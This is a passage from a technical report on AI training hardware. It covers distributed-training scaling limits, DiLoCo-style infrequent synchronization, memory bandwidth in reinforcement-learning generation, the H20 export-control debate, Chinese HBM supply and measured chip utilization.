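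| 2 trillion parameters, GB300 | 8,192 tokens per chip | 4,096 to 12,288 chips | 2% lower |

Software accounts for part of the difference. On a shortened version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Fan and colleagues' program kept 98% of its speed per chip when scaled from 256 to 1,024 chips, while another Nvidia program kept 79%. The slower program spent more time waiting for weights, and much of that wait was for the last chip in a group to start its transfer. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), from Meta, reports that new communication software shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12%.

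The kind of traffic that limits a large run depends on the model. *MCCL* (2026), which describes a communication library, reports that with 1,024 chips in one pipeline stage, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama spends 0.7% of training time on data-parallel traffic and 34% on tensor-parallel traffic. For DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, data-parallel traffic takes 13%, nearly all of it for the experts' weights, and expert-parallel traffic takes 52%. *X-MoE* (2025) also found that the delay in sending tokens to experts became the main bottleneck when a fixed batch for a 55-billion-parameter model was spread over 1,024 chips.

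### How far ordinary training can scale

No one has published measurements from a training run on millions of chips, so estimates at that scale depend on theory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that tries every way of dividing a run among chips and picks the fastest. It rests on several assumptions:

- The run lasts three months and uses 20 training tokens per parameter.
- For dense models, the batch grows with the sixth root of training compute.
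- Chips never fail, and every expert receives the same number of tokens.
- Most communication can overlap with computation.

One analysis defines the end of efficient scaling as the point where utilization falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. Dense models reach that point at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP on H100s and 3 × 10^28 on A100s. Adding chips still speeds up training after that, but with diminishing returns. If bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilization falls roughly in inverse proportion to the third or fourth root of the number of chips. With the fourth root, 16 times as many chips do 8 times as much work.

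Their equations also show how the threshold depends on the hardware. If the weights are in the chips' ordinary memory, combining the equations gives:

threshold ∝ (batch size ÷ layers)² × (training time)² × (network bandwidth)⁴ × (memory bandwidth)² ÷ (sparsity × (arithmetic rate)⁴)

Sparsity is the ratio of total to active weights in the model's expert layers. Halving network bandwidth lowers the threshold 16-fold, and halving memory bandwidth lowers it 4-fold. Faster arithmetic also lowers it, because a faster chip needs more bandwidth to stay fully used, so the H100 has a slightly lower threshold than the A100 despite twice the network bandwidth.

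The H800's slower NVLink probably leaves the threshold unchanged. The calculation treats each server as a single large chip, so the network between servers is the bottleneck. If every link in a cluster ran at the H800's NVLink speed, the formula would give about 7 × 10^28 FLOP, which is still higher than the limit set by the network. If a policy cut the network cards' bandwidth by the same proportion as the H800's NVLink was cut, the threshold would fall 26-fold, to about 7 × 10^26 FLOP.

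With a much faster network, delay becomes the main obstacle. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that each matrix multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication delay. They estimate that this minimum time starts to reduce utilization for training runs of about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, and that runs above about 2 × 10^31 FLOP can't be finished within three months, however many chips the developer has.

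The upper limit on training compute comes from operations that must happen in order. A model with 100 layers needs at least 400 consecutive multiplications per training step, which take at least 3.6 milliseconds, so at most about 2.2 billion steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per step, the run could process 8.6 × 10^15 tokens, enough to train a model with about 430 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Training it would take 2.2 × 10^31 FLOP.

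Real delays may be longer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports network delays of up to tens of microseconds in a large cluster, though only for pipeline and data-parallel traffic. If every multiplication took 30 microseconds instead of 9, both latency thresholds would fall 11-fold.

### Comparison with current runs

When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph published their estimate in 2024, 10^28 FLOP was about 100 times the largest training run at that time. They cite a growth rate of 4.2 times a year. If that has continued, the largest runs in late 2026 use about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, or a tenth of the H100 threshold. Leading developers rarely publish enough to check this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose size and training data are public, took only about 10^25 FLOP.

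At the speed Fan and colleagues measured, their 12,288 chips would perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Reaching 2 × 10^28 FLOP in the same time would take about 2.4 million chips.

Rack-scale systems should raise the threshold. In the formula, the threshold is proportional to the square of the number of chips NVLink connects, so moving from 8 chips to 72 raises it 81-fold. With the GB300's other specifications, the bandwidth threshold would be about 5 × 10^30 FLOP, slightly above the point where delay starts to reduce utilization. This rough extrapolation suggests that the number of chips in each NVLink group matters as much as the speed of the links.

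The batch size assumption may also be too pessimistic. DeepSeek trained V3 with 63 million tokens per step, while the formula's 2 × 10^28 estimate assumes 4 million. V3 also has 61 layers instead of 100, which raises the threshold, but its sparsity lowers it. Together, these differences raise the threshold more than 20-fold. V3 otherwise fits the formula fairly well, since DeepSeek trained it on about 22 tokens per parameter.

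Erdil and Schneider-Joseph tested a more optimistic rule from earlier DeepSeek research, in which batch size grows with roughly the cube root of training compute. In their simulator, this raised the threshold for H100s from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Uncertainty about batch size therefore affects the threshold more than any plausible difference in chip specifications does.

### Synchronizing less often

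Developers can also avoid most data-parallel traffic by letting the copies of a model drift apart for a while. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known method of this kind at Google DeepMind. It works as follows:

1. Several groups of chips, called workers or learners, start with the same weights and train on different data.
2. Each worker takes H ordinary training steps, using only its own gradients.
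3. Each worker subtracts its new weights from its old ones. The difference is its "outer gradient".
4. The workers average their outer gradients.
5. A second optimizer, which carries some momentum over from earlier rounds, applies the average to the old weights. All the workers continue from the result.

In symbols, with M workers and weights θ:

Δ = (1/M) × sum over workers of (θ_old − θ_worker)

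θ_new = OuterOptimizer(θ_old, Δ)

If the outer optimizer simply subtracted Δ, its update would be the same as averaging the workers' weights. Douillard and colleagues got much better models by using momentum in the outer optimizer.

Synchronizing once every H steps instead of every step divides the ratio of communication time to computation time by H. In the DiLoCo paper's test, eight workers matched fully synchronized training while communicating 500 times less. At that rate, a chip that would otherwise need 50 GB/s of network bandwidth needs only 0.1 GB/s on average. A worker can be an entire cluster, with tensor, pipeline or expert parallelism inside it. DiLoCo reduces only the traffic between workers, so it does not help with the H800's slower NVLink.

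In the original DiLoCo, workers send all their data at once and wait for the exchange to finish. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, divides the model into fragments and synchronizes them at different times while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026), from Google, also removes the need for workers to keep pace with one another. Each worker sends fragments to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. The program waits for a short grace period, then merges whatever has arrived, giving more weight to workers that have processed more tokens. The team used 24 fragments and exchanged one per step, which took about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

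This also limits the damage from hardware failures, which the Erdil and Schneider-Joseph model leaves out. The team simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average, a rate it calls aggressive. With 150,000 chips, a chip would fail every three and a half minutes on average. The table shows the share of cluster time spent on useful steps.

| | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
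|---|---|---|---|
| One synchronized run that can continue with fewer chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Eight independent workers | 98% | 88% | 80% |

Google DeepMind (2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model this way in four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, about 1% of the speed of a single 400-gigabit network card.

The largest such run by compute may be the one reported in *Covenant-72B* (2026), which calls it the largest collaborative decentralized pretraining run to date. Participants, who could join and leave freely, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a seventh of what the same rule gives for V3's pretraining.

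### The effect on learning per operation

Infrequent synchronization changes how the model learns, so two runs with equal achieved compute can differ in effective compute. Workers that train separately between synchronizations make updates that partly conflict, and averaging may discard some of what each worker has learned.

The most direct test at equal FLOP found no such penalty. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) fitted formulas for how DiLoCo's prediction error changes with model size. They predicted that DiLoCo would often beat ordinary data parallelism on the same number of tokens. Tests on models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters confirmed this, with less than a hundredth of the communication.

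The Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens with eight workers and got almost the same results as ordinary training. Without simulated failures, its method averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on vision benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. Results were similar for dense models of up to 9 billion parameters and for two mixture-of-experts models.

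A small loss of learning might not show up in benchmark averages. After further training, the 5-billion-parameter DiLoCo model scored 18.6 on a knowledge test, where the ordinary model scored 21.4, and 35.4 on a mathematics test, where the ordinary model scored 23.8. Such large differences in both directions suggest that the scores are too noisy to detect an effect of a few percent.

Other results are less favorable. The team notes that Acker and colleagues found in 2025 that their version of DiLoCo did worse than data parallelism even in pretraining. The team's tests on a mixture of two generations of Google chips also show that higher utilization can reduce learning. The workers ran at different speeds, so the slowest held the others back and the cluster did useful work only 84% of the time. Merging updates as soon as any one worker was ready raised this to 100%, but the average vision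 score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace period brought the score back up to 37.0 without lowering the share of useful time.

Quality can also decline as the number of workers grows. *SPICE* (2026) has each worker exchange a small part of its weights with many others, rather than a large part with a few. It reports that this limits the decline and can improve quality when bandwidth is scarce. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* replaces exact averaging with approximate averaging and runs part of it during computation. This substantially raised utilization on models of up to about a billion parameters, while training progress was comparable to, or nearly the same as, DiLoCo's.

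A training method that communicates less can be worthwhile even if it modestly reduces learning per operation. In the simulation with 1.2 million chips, using eight workers raised useful time from 58% to 88%, so achieved compute rose by 52%. Learning per operation would have to fall by 34% to cancel that gain. The potential gain is much smaller on a small, reliable cluster with a fast network.

Rare synchronization would also make limits on network bandwidth less effective, such as the 1 GB/s limit on outside communication that the Bureau of Industry and Security suggested in 2023 for sealed sets of AI chips. If each set contained 256 H100s running at 40% utilization and processed 4 million tokens per step, exchanging 16-bit updates at 1 GB/s would take as long as about 17 training steps, whatever the size of the model. Ordinary data parallelism would leave the chips idle most of the time,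 but DiLoCo could finish the exchange in the background if it synchronized every 24 steps.

Eight such sets would contain 2,048 chips, the same number DeepSeek used for V3. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 390 sets, far more than the 8 to 16 workers in Google's experiments.

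## Memory bandwidth in pretraining and reinforcement learning

The A800 and H800 have reduced link speed, while the H20 has reduced arithmetic speed. The H20's peak rate is only about 15% of the H100's, but its memory is slightly faster. How much this hampers a developer depends on the stage of training. Pretraining, in which a model learns from existing text, consists mostly of large matrix multiplications and needs fast arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model learns from answers it generates, and the speed of generating them depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

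### The roofline model

In the roofline model, a program's maximum speed is the smaller of two limits, the chip's peak arithmetic rate and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the program performs per byte moved. At 10 operations per byte, an H100 can run at no more than 33.5 trillion FLOP/s (3.35 terabytes per second × 10), or about 3% of its peak. The two limits are equal when the number of operations per byte reaches the break-even point, the peak rate divided by the memory bandwidth.

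| Chip | Peak 16-bit rate (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Break-even (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H800 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 206 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 37 |
| Ascend 910C | 752–800 | 3.2 | 235–250 |

How To Scale Your Model works out the operations per byte of a matrix multiplication. Suppose a chip multiplies B tokens, each represented by D numbers, by a weight matrix with D rows and F columns. This takes 2BDF operations. With 16-bit numbers, the chip reads 2BD bytes for the tokens and 2DF for the weights, then writes 2BF bytes of results:

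operations per byte = BDF ÷ (BD + DF + BF)

If B is much smaller than D and F, the result is approximately B. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every token in the batch, so a larger batch means more arithmetic per byte read. An H100 therefore needs about 295 tokens per batch to keep its arithmetic units busy, while an H20 needs only 37. Switching to 8-bit numbers barely changes these thresholds, because arithmetic is twice as fast but each weight takes half as many bytes.

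### Pretraining

In pretraining, the text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. In the earlier example of a GPT-3-sized model, a microbatch has 2,048 tokens, the width is 12,288, and each chip holds 6,144 columns of the first feed-forward matrix. The formula gives 1,365 operations per byte, more than four times the H100's break-even point. If a policy halved the H100's memory bandwidth, the break-even point would rise to 590, and this multiplication could still run at the chip's peak rate.

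Other parts of pretraining depend on memory bandwidth. Adding two 16-bit numbers and storing the result takes one operation and moves six bytes. Developers reduce this memory traffic by merging several small operations, so intermediate results don't have to go back to memory. The AI developer Reflection did this for its Beam model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

The optimizer also moves a lot of data for little arithmetic, but it runs only once per step. Each chip in the GPT-3 example holds 1.82 billion weights. If the optimizer moves 30 bytes per weight, the update takes about 16 milliseconds on an H100, compared with 2.16 seconds for the step's matrix arithmetic at peak speed.

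### Generating text

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* compares the two phases of running a language model with training. In the first, prefill, the model can process all the prompt's tokens together, as in training, and arithmetic often limits its speed. In the second, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to read the weights again for every new token.

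When the chip is generating a single answer, B is 1, and the chip performs about one operation per byte. Under the roofline model, an H100 could then use only 0.3% of its peak arithmetic rate. An H20 would be 19% faster, because its memory bandwidth is 19% higher.

When a chip generates many answers together, each reading of the weights serves all of them. But every answer has its own cache of results from earlier tokens, called the key-value (KV) cache, which the chip reads each time it adds a token to that answer. Larger batches don't reduce the amount of cache read per answer.

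In a GPT-3-sized model with ordinary attention, the weights take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits, and the cache for a 2,048-token sequence takes up 9.7 gigabytes. Generating each new token at that length takes about 360 billion operations. A larger batch spreads the reading of the weights over more tokens, but the chip still has to read 9.7 gigabytes of cache for each token, so it can perform at most 37 operations per byte at any batch size. That is about the H20's break-even point and an eighth of the H100's.

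*Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) found that as batches grow, throughput levels off because memory bandwidth is saturated, while most of the arithmetic capacity stays idle.

A model's design can ease or worsen the memory-bandwidth limit. Somala writes in *Ban the H20*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, that DeepSeek's attention method shrinks the cache by more than 90%. A 90% cut would raise the ceiling in the GPT-3 example from 37 to about 370 operations per byte, above the H100's break-even point. Mixture-of-experts designs worsen the limit. In DeepSeek-V3, each token uses 8 of 256 routed experts, so an expert receives one in 32 tokens on average. An H100 system would need about 9,400 answers in progress, instead of 295, to reach the break-even point in the expert layers.

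At very small batch sizes, other delays can matter more than memory bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models with 7–8 billion parameters generating one answer at a time. The H100 used only 27% of its peak memory bandwidth, while the L4, whose peak is less than a tenth of the H100's, used 81% of its own.

### Generation in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning repeats a cycle, which Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe as follows:

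1. The model generates several answers to each task in a batch.
2. A program or another model scores the answers.
3. The training system updates the weights, using the scores to favor better answers.
4. The chips that generate text receive the new weights.

The model needs to write new answers after each update because its behavior has changed. Some of this work is wasted. In one common method, the model learns from differences in score among answers to the same task, so it learns nothing from a group of answers with equal scores.

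Generation often takes most of the time in reinforcement learning, even though it accounts for only a quarter of the operations when the system trains once on every token it generates. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active weight, and training on it takes 6.

| Training run | What the share refers to | Share spent on generation |
|---|---|---|
| CantoneseLLM v2, first stage (30 billion and 8 billion parameters) | Time | 23% and 37% |
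| Production tasks with shorter and longer answers | Time per step | 49% and 58% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Time per step | 58–71% |
| CantoneseLLM v2, second stage (8 billion and 30 billion) | Time per step | 81% and 87% |
| Code and mathematics models, answers up to 16,000 tokens | Time | 84% and 91% |
| Models with answers of 32,000 tokens or more | Time | Over 95% |
| Olmo 3 (32 billion and 7 billion) | Chips | 71% and 78% |
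| Beam | Chips | 80–84% |

Answer length explains much of the variation. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports both low and high shares within one project and attributes the high ones to longer reasoning. *History Rhymes* (2025), the source of the figures for code and mathematics models, found a similar increase with length. Gholipour and colleagues, who measured the production tasks, cite earlier studies that found shares of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%, and attribute their own lower shares to shorter answers.

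A few very long answers can hold up an entire batch. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, *EfficientRollout* (2026) found that half the answers finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last one took about 123 seconds. By the end, each read of the weights from memory served only a few answers, so the chips performed very few operations per byte read.

To avoid waiting for the slowest answer, many developers generate answers and train at the same time on separate chips. The model then trains on answers from a slightly older version of itself. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, reports that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 20 servers for generation and 8 for training, and that the training chips still sat idle 75% of the time, waiting for answers.

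*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) found that generation used 87% of the energy in that model's reasoning-specific post-training. The paper's figures also allow a rough estimate of utilization. The training chips processed about 18.7 billion tokens, which at 8 FLOP per weight per token, for generation and training together, required 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP. This post-training took about 97,000 H100-hours, or 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP of nominal compute, so utilization was only about 1.4%, compared with 39% in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. The estimate leaves out attention and any answers the system generated but didn't train on, so the true figure was somewhat higher.

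Reinforcement learning's share of total training varies even more. All of V3's post-training took about 0.2% of its chip-hours. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, reasoning-specific post-training took about 8% of the chip-hours in the final runs.

Reflection used more chip time for reinforcement learning than for pretraining when it trained Beam. It pretrained the model on 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days, then used about 10,500 for roughly four weeks of reinforcement learning. In that second stage, 3.9 to 5.4 chips were generating for every chip that was training. Generation therefore took roughly 55% of the chip time in the two stages combined.

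An experiment on small models suggests that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grows with the total compute budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated that this share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. The trend may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger.

### The H20 in reinforcement learning

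The H20's specifications suggest that it should train at about 0.15 times the H100's speed and generate at about 1.2 times its speed. If an H100 run spends a share g of its time on generation and the rest on training, the H20's relative speed is:

speed relative to H100 = 1 ÷ (g/1.2 + (1 − g)/0.15)

Suppose an H100 run takes 100 hours, half for generation and half for training. The same number of H20s would need 42 hours for generation and 333 for training, or 375 in total, which is 0.27 times the H100's speed. If generation takes 90 of the 100 hours, the H20s need 75 hours for generation and 67 for training, and their relative speed rises to 0.71. The H20 matches the H100 only when generation takes about 97% of the H100 run.

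The H20 has 0.15 of the H100's nominal compute, whatever the workload. This figure understates the H20's relative speed by a factor of 1.8 when generation takes half the time, and by a factor of 4.7 when it takes 90%. The H800 has the same nominal compute as the H100 but can take up to about 27% longer per step in pretraining with tensor parallelism, so nominal compute can overstate its speed.

In measurements, the H20 performed somewhat worse than its specifications suggest. In *AReaL-Hex*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared the cost per token on H20s and H800s for models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, assuming rental prices of $1.85 an hour for the H20 and $5.28 for the H800. Dividing these prices by the costs per token gives the H20 about 0.95 times the H800's speed in generation and about 0.11 times in training. The H800 is a fair stand-in for the H100 here because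 the two have the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth.

| Share of time spent on generation | H20's relative speed, from specifications | H20's relative speed, from measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 95% | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 0.95 |

### Batch size, memory capacity and mixed clusters

The factor of 1.2 assumes that memory bandwidth limits both chips. If only the weights are counted as memory reads, the H20 reaches its peak arithmetic rate at 37 answers per batch, and the H100 overtakes it at 44. At 100 answers per batch, the H20 generates at 0.44 times the H100's speed. In a run that spends 90% of its time on generation, this lowers the H20's overall relative speed from 0.71 to 0.37. Long answers reduce this disadvantage because the chips have to read more cache.

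The H20 has more memory than the H100, 96 gigabytes compared with 80. After loading the weights of the GPT-3-sized model, eight H100s have room for the caches of about 30 answers of 2,048 tokens, while eight H20s have room for 43. Reading the entire memory takes about 24 milliseconds on either chip. The H20s would therefore generate 43% more tokens per second, rather than the 19% more expected from their higher bandwidth alone.

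The formula also assumes that a developer has only one type of chip. In a mixed cluster, H20s can generate the answers while faster chips do the training. Yan and colleagues compared three clusters that cost about the same to rent: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and a mix of 24 H800s and 24 H20s. The mixed cluster cut the time for reinforcement learning by a factor of 1.49 to 2.67.

Nominal compute can be even more misleading in a mixed cluster. Suppose a developer has 1,000 H100s, with 800 generating and 200 training, a ratio similar to Beam's. The developer could replace the 800 generating chips with 667 H20s according to the specifications, or with 842 according to Yan and colleagues' measurements. In either case, the run would be just as fast, but the cluster's nominal compute would fall by about two-thirds.

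### The dispute over the H20

Critics of H20 sales argued that the export rules had focused on pretraining and overlooked generation. Somala called the chip a loophole and wrote that it could generate 20% more tokens per second than the H100 at peak, with 25% less delay between tokens at small batch sizes. He expected generation to matter more as developers built reasoning models, AI agents and automated research systems.

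IFP, a US think tank, made a similar case shortly before the government restricted the H20 in April 2025. It said that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million of the chips, worth $16 billion. IFP proposed either adding memory bandwidth to the export test or restricting any datacenter chip packaged with the kinds of HBM that were already controlled when sold separately. It also argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it could make, so producing H20s for China left less manufacturing capacity for American buyers.

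The claim that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 holds only under some conditions. The figure closely matches the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths, so it applies when bandwidth limits both. Yan and colleagues found the H20 slightly slower than the H800 at generation. Somala noted that DeepSeek's smaller cache makes arithmetic, where the H100 has a large advantage, more important for short and medium-length texts. The critics have a much stronger case for their broader point that an export test based only on arithmetic greatly underrated the H20 for reinforcement learning and for serving users.

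Nvidia's defense was mainly about the market. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding China would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He was defending sales to China in general, and his argument doesn't depend on whether the H20 is good at generation.

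The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what Chinese developers would use instead. Epoch AI gives some support to Nvidia's concern about losing the market. It argues that export controls push more work onto Huawei's chips, and that feedback from Chinese developers could help Huawei improve its software. But it also finds that Huawei can't make nearly enough chips to catch up with Nvidia this decade, and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. Restricting sales probably reduces the computing power available in China, at least in the short term.

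Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed datacenter chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. In November, interim chief executive Colette Kress said that the company was no longer shipping them, but she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

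### Memory for Chinese-made chips

Chinese chipmakers also need HBM, and the United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024. Chinese companies stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks before the restrictions took effect. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will use up the rest of its share in 2026. It expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips that year, using memory from several sources:

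| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | Memory bandwidth per chip (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 4.0 |

Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling figures are highly speculative. It estimates that all these chips together have the arithmetic capacity of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship in 2026.

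The shortage affects the design of the chips as well as their number. The 950PR and 950DT use the same processor, with a nominal compute of about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, but the 950PR has only 40% of the memory bandwidth. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, where slow memory matters less, and saved its scarce HBM for the 950DT. If a reinforcement-learning run on 950DTs spent 90% of its time on generation, and memory bandwidth limited generation throughout, the same number of 950PRs would run it at 0.43 times the speed. Huawei's customers could avoid much of this loss with a mixed cluster that generates on 950DTs and trains on 950PRs.

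HBM has become more expensive outside China too. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* reports that its price rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. Demand then pushed up the price of all types of memory in 2026. Nvidia had planned to give its Rubin Ultra chip a terabyte of memory, but Epoch AI cites reports that it is now considering as little as 192 gigabytes.

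Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will increase its HBM production capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Counting only Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable HBM will be 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte of memory will probably grow from 2.7 times to about 9 times. Huawei's slower chips would therefore account for almost as much of the gap in 2028 as its shortage of memory.

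## Measured utilization on unrestricted, restricted and Chinese-made chips

In theory, a training step that uses tensor parallelism without overlapping communication and computation takes about 6% longer on an A800 than on an A100, and about 27% longer on an H800 than on an H100. A direct test would run the same program on both chips of a pair, with the same model, number of chips and network. Published benchmarks of the A800 and H800 generally compare them with other chips instead. No documented test supports the slowdowns the press reported in 2023.

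### The figures from 2023

LBCI's *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* (2023), a reprint of a Reuters story from that May, reports that industry experts expected the H800 to take 10–30% longer than Nvidia's fastest chips on some AI tasks. The only named source for this range is Naveen Rao, then head of MosaicML, a startup that helped customers train models on limited hardware. Rao was making a forecast, since Nvidia had announced the H800 in March and was not yet shipping it in large numbers.

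Rao's estimate of a 10% to 30% "system slowdown" was reasonable. An H800's step takes 10% longer than an H100's if exposed NVLink traffic on the H100 takes 9% as long as the rest of the step, and 30% longer if it takes 32% as long. In the GPT-3 example, the figure is 28%. But "slowdown" could also mean a loss of speed, and a 30% loss of speed would make each step take 43% longer.

The evidence for the A800 figure is much weaker. AleksandarK, in *NVIDIA A800 China-Tailored GPU Performance within 70% of A100*, credits the figure to the Chinese website MyDrivers and describes no test. AleksandarK then estimates the A800's peak arithmetic rates by multiplying the A100's by 0.7, although Nvidia had left those rates unchanged.

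An A800 running at 70% of the A100's speed would take 43% longer to do the same work. Slower NVLink could cause that delay only if exposed NVLink traffic on the A100 took six times as long as everything else. Chang and colleagues found that tensor-parallel communication took only about 8–11% of the time on A100s with NVLink. The 70% figure may loosely refer to the ratio of the two chips' NVLink bandwidths (400 to 600 GB/s, or 67%), but it is not usable as an estimate of training speed.

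### Academic benchmarks

*Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture* (2024) tested the H800 against the A100 and the RTX 4090, a gaming card. The H800's 8-bit arithmetic was almost twice as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic for large matrices, and its energy efficiency was 1.33 times the A100's. Multiplying matrices on a single chip doesn't use NVLink, so these results don't measure the effect of the cap on the H800's NVLink bandwidth.

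*Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (2023) compared the A800 with consumer cards and tested one type of consumer card with and without NVLink. In five setups for lightweight fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights, the cards without NVLink were 0.3% to 15% slower. Pretraining sends far more data between chips, but the wide range shows how much the slowdown from a slow link depends on the task.

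*HOCCL* (2026) trained GPT-style models with 6.7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 32 H800s to compare communication software rather than chips. It lists the H800's NVLink bandwidth as 400 GB/s in one direction, twice what DeepSeek's engineers report, probably because one-way and two-way figures are often confused.

In *Hiding Communication Cost in Distributed LLM Training via Micro-batch Co-execution*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) used A800s, A100s and H100s in very different systems. The A800 cluster had eight servers, while the A100 system had one. Each A800 had 12.5 GB/s of network bandwidth, a quarter of the 50 GB/s available to each H100.

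Wang and colleagues also estimated the traffic in Meta's training of Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters. With 8,192 H100s, each chip sends 441 GB over NVLink per step, which takes 0.98 seconds at 450 GB/s. On an H800, it would take 2.2 seconds. Meta's Llama 3 paper gives a batch of about 16.8 million tokens and a speed of 430 trillion FLOP/s per chip, so a step took about 11.7 seconds. By this rough estimate, the extra 1.2 seconds on an H800 would make each step at most 10% longer.

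That is much less than 27%, for two reasons. Llama 3.1 is a third wider than GPT-3, so it does more arithmetic per byte sent. The H100s also ran at 43% of their peak, and the other losses in the step would be the same on an H800.

### Published training runs

Many developers report MFU for their training runs, which allows a broader comparison. *DTX* (2026) collects figures for four large models from before the export controls: 21.3% for GPT-3, 32.5% for Gopher, 30.2% for MT-NLG and 46.2% for PaLM. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, later reported 55.2% for its MegaScale training system on 12,288 Nvidia A100-generation chips.

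The most detailed account of a large run on Huawei's chips is *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), from the company's own Pangu team. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of new training software on Huawei's Ascend 910C. The table adds these results to those for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Reflection's Beam. All percentages are relative to the chips' 16-bit peak.

| Model | Chips | Type | Precision | MFU |
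|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaScale, 175 billion parameters | 12,288 of the A100 generation | Dense | 16-bit | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 8,192–16,384 H100 | Dense | 16-bit | 38–43% |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300 | Mixture of experts | 16-bit peak | 21%, or 18% with restarts |
| Tests with up to 66 billion | 64 A800 | Mostly dense | 16-bit | Up to 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 2,048 H800 | Mixture of experts | Mostly 8-bit | 38.9% or 43.7% |
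| Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion | About 6,000 Ascend 910B | Mixture of experts | 16-bit | 30.0% |
| Test with 7 billion | 64 Ascend 910C | Dense | 16-bit | 48.0% |
| Test with 505 billion | 384 Ascend 910C | Mixture of experts | 16-bit | 19.1% |

DeepSeek-V3 is the table's only full pretraining run on H800s. The A800 row comes from Wang and colleagues' tests. The 505-billion-parameter run was a short demonstration whose figures cover only 21 steps.

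Like DeepSeek, the Pangu team adapted its model to its own chip, the Ascend 910B. It built a simulator of the chip, compared about 10,000 model shapes and chose one with 61 layers, a width of 7,680 and 256 routed experts per layer. The team explains that the chip has high arithmetic throughput relative to its memory and link bandwidth, which favors wide models. Unlike DeepSeek, the team split each layer across eight chips.

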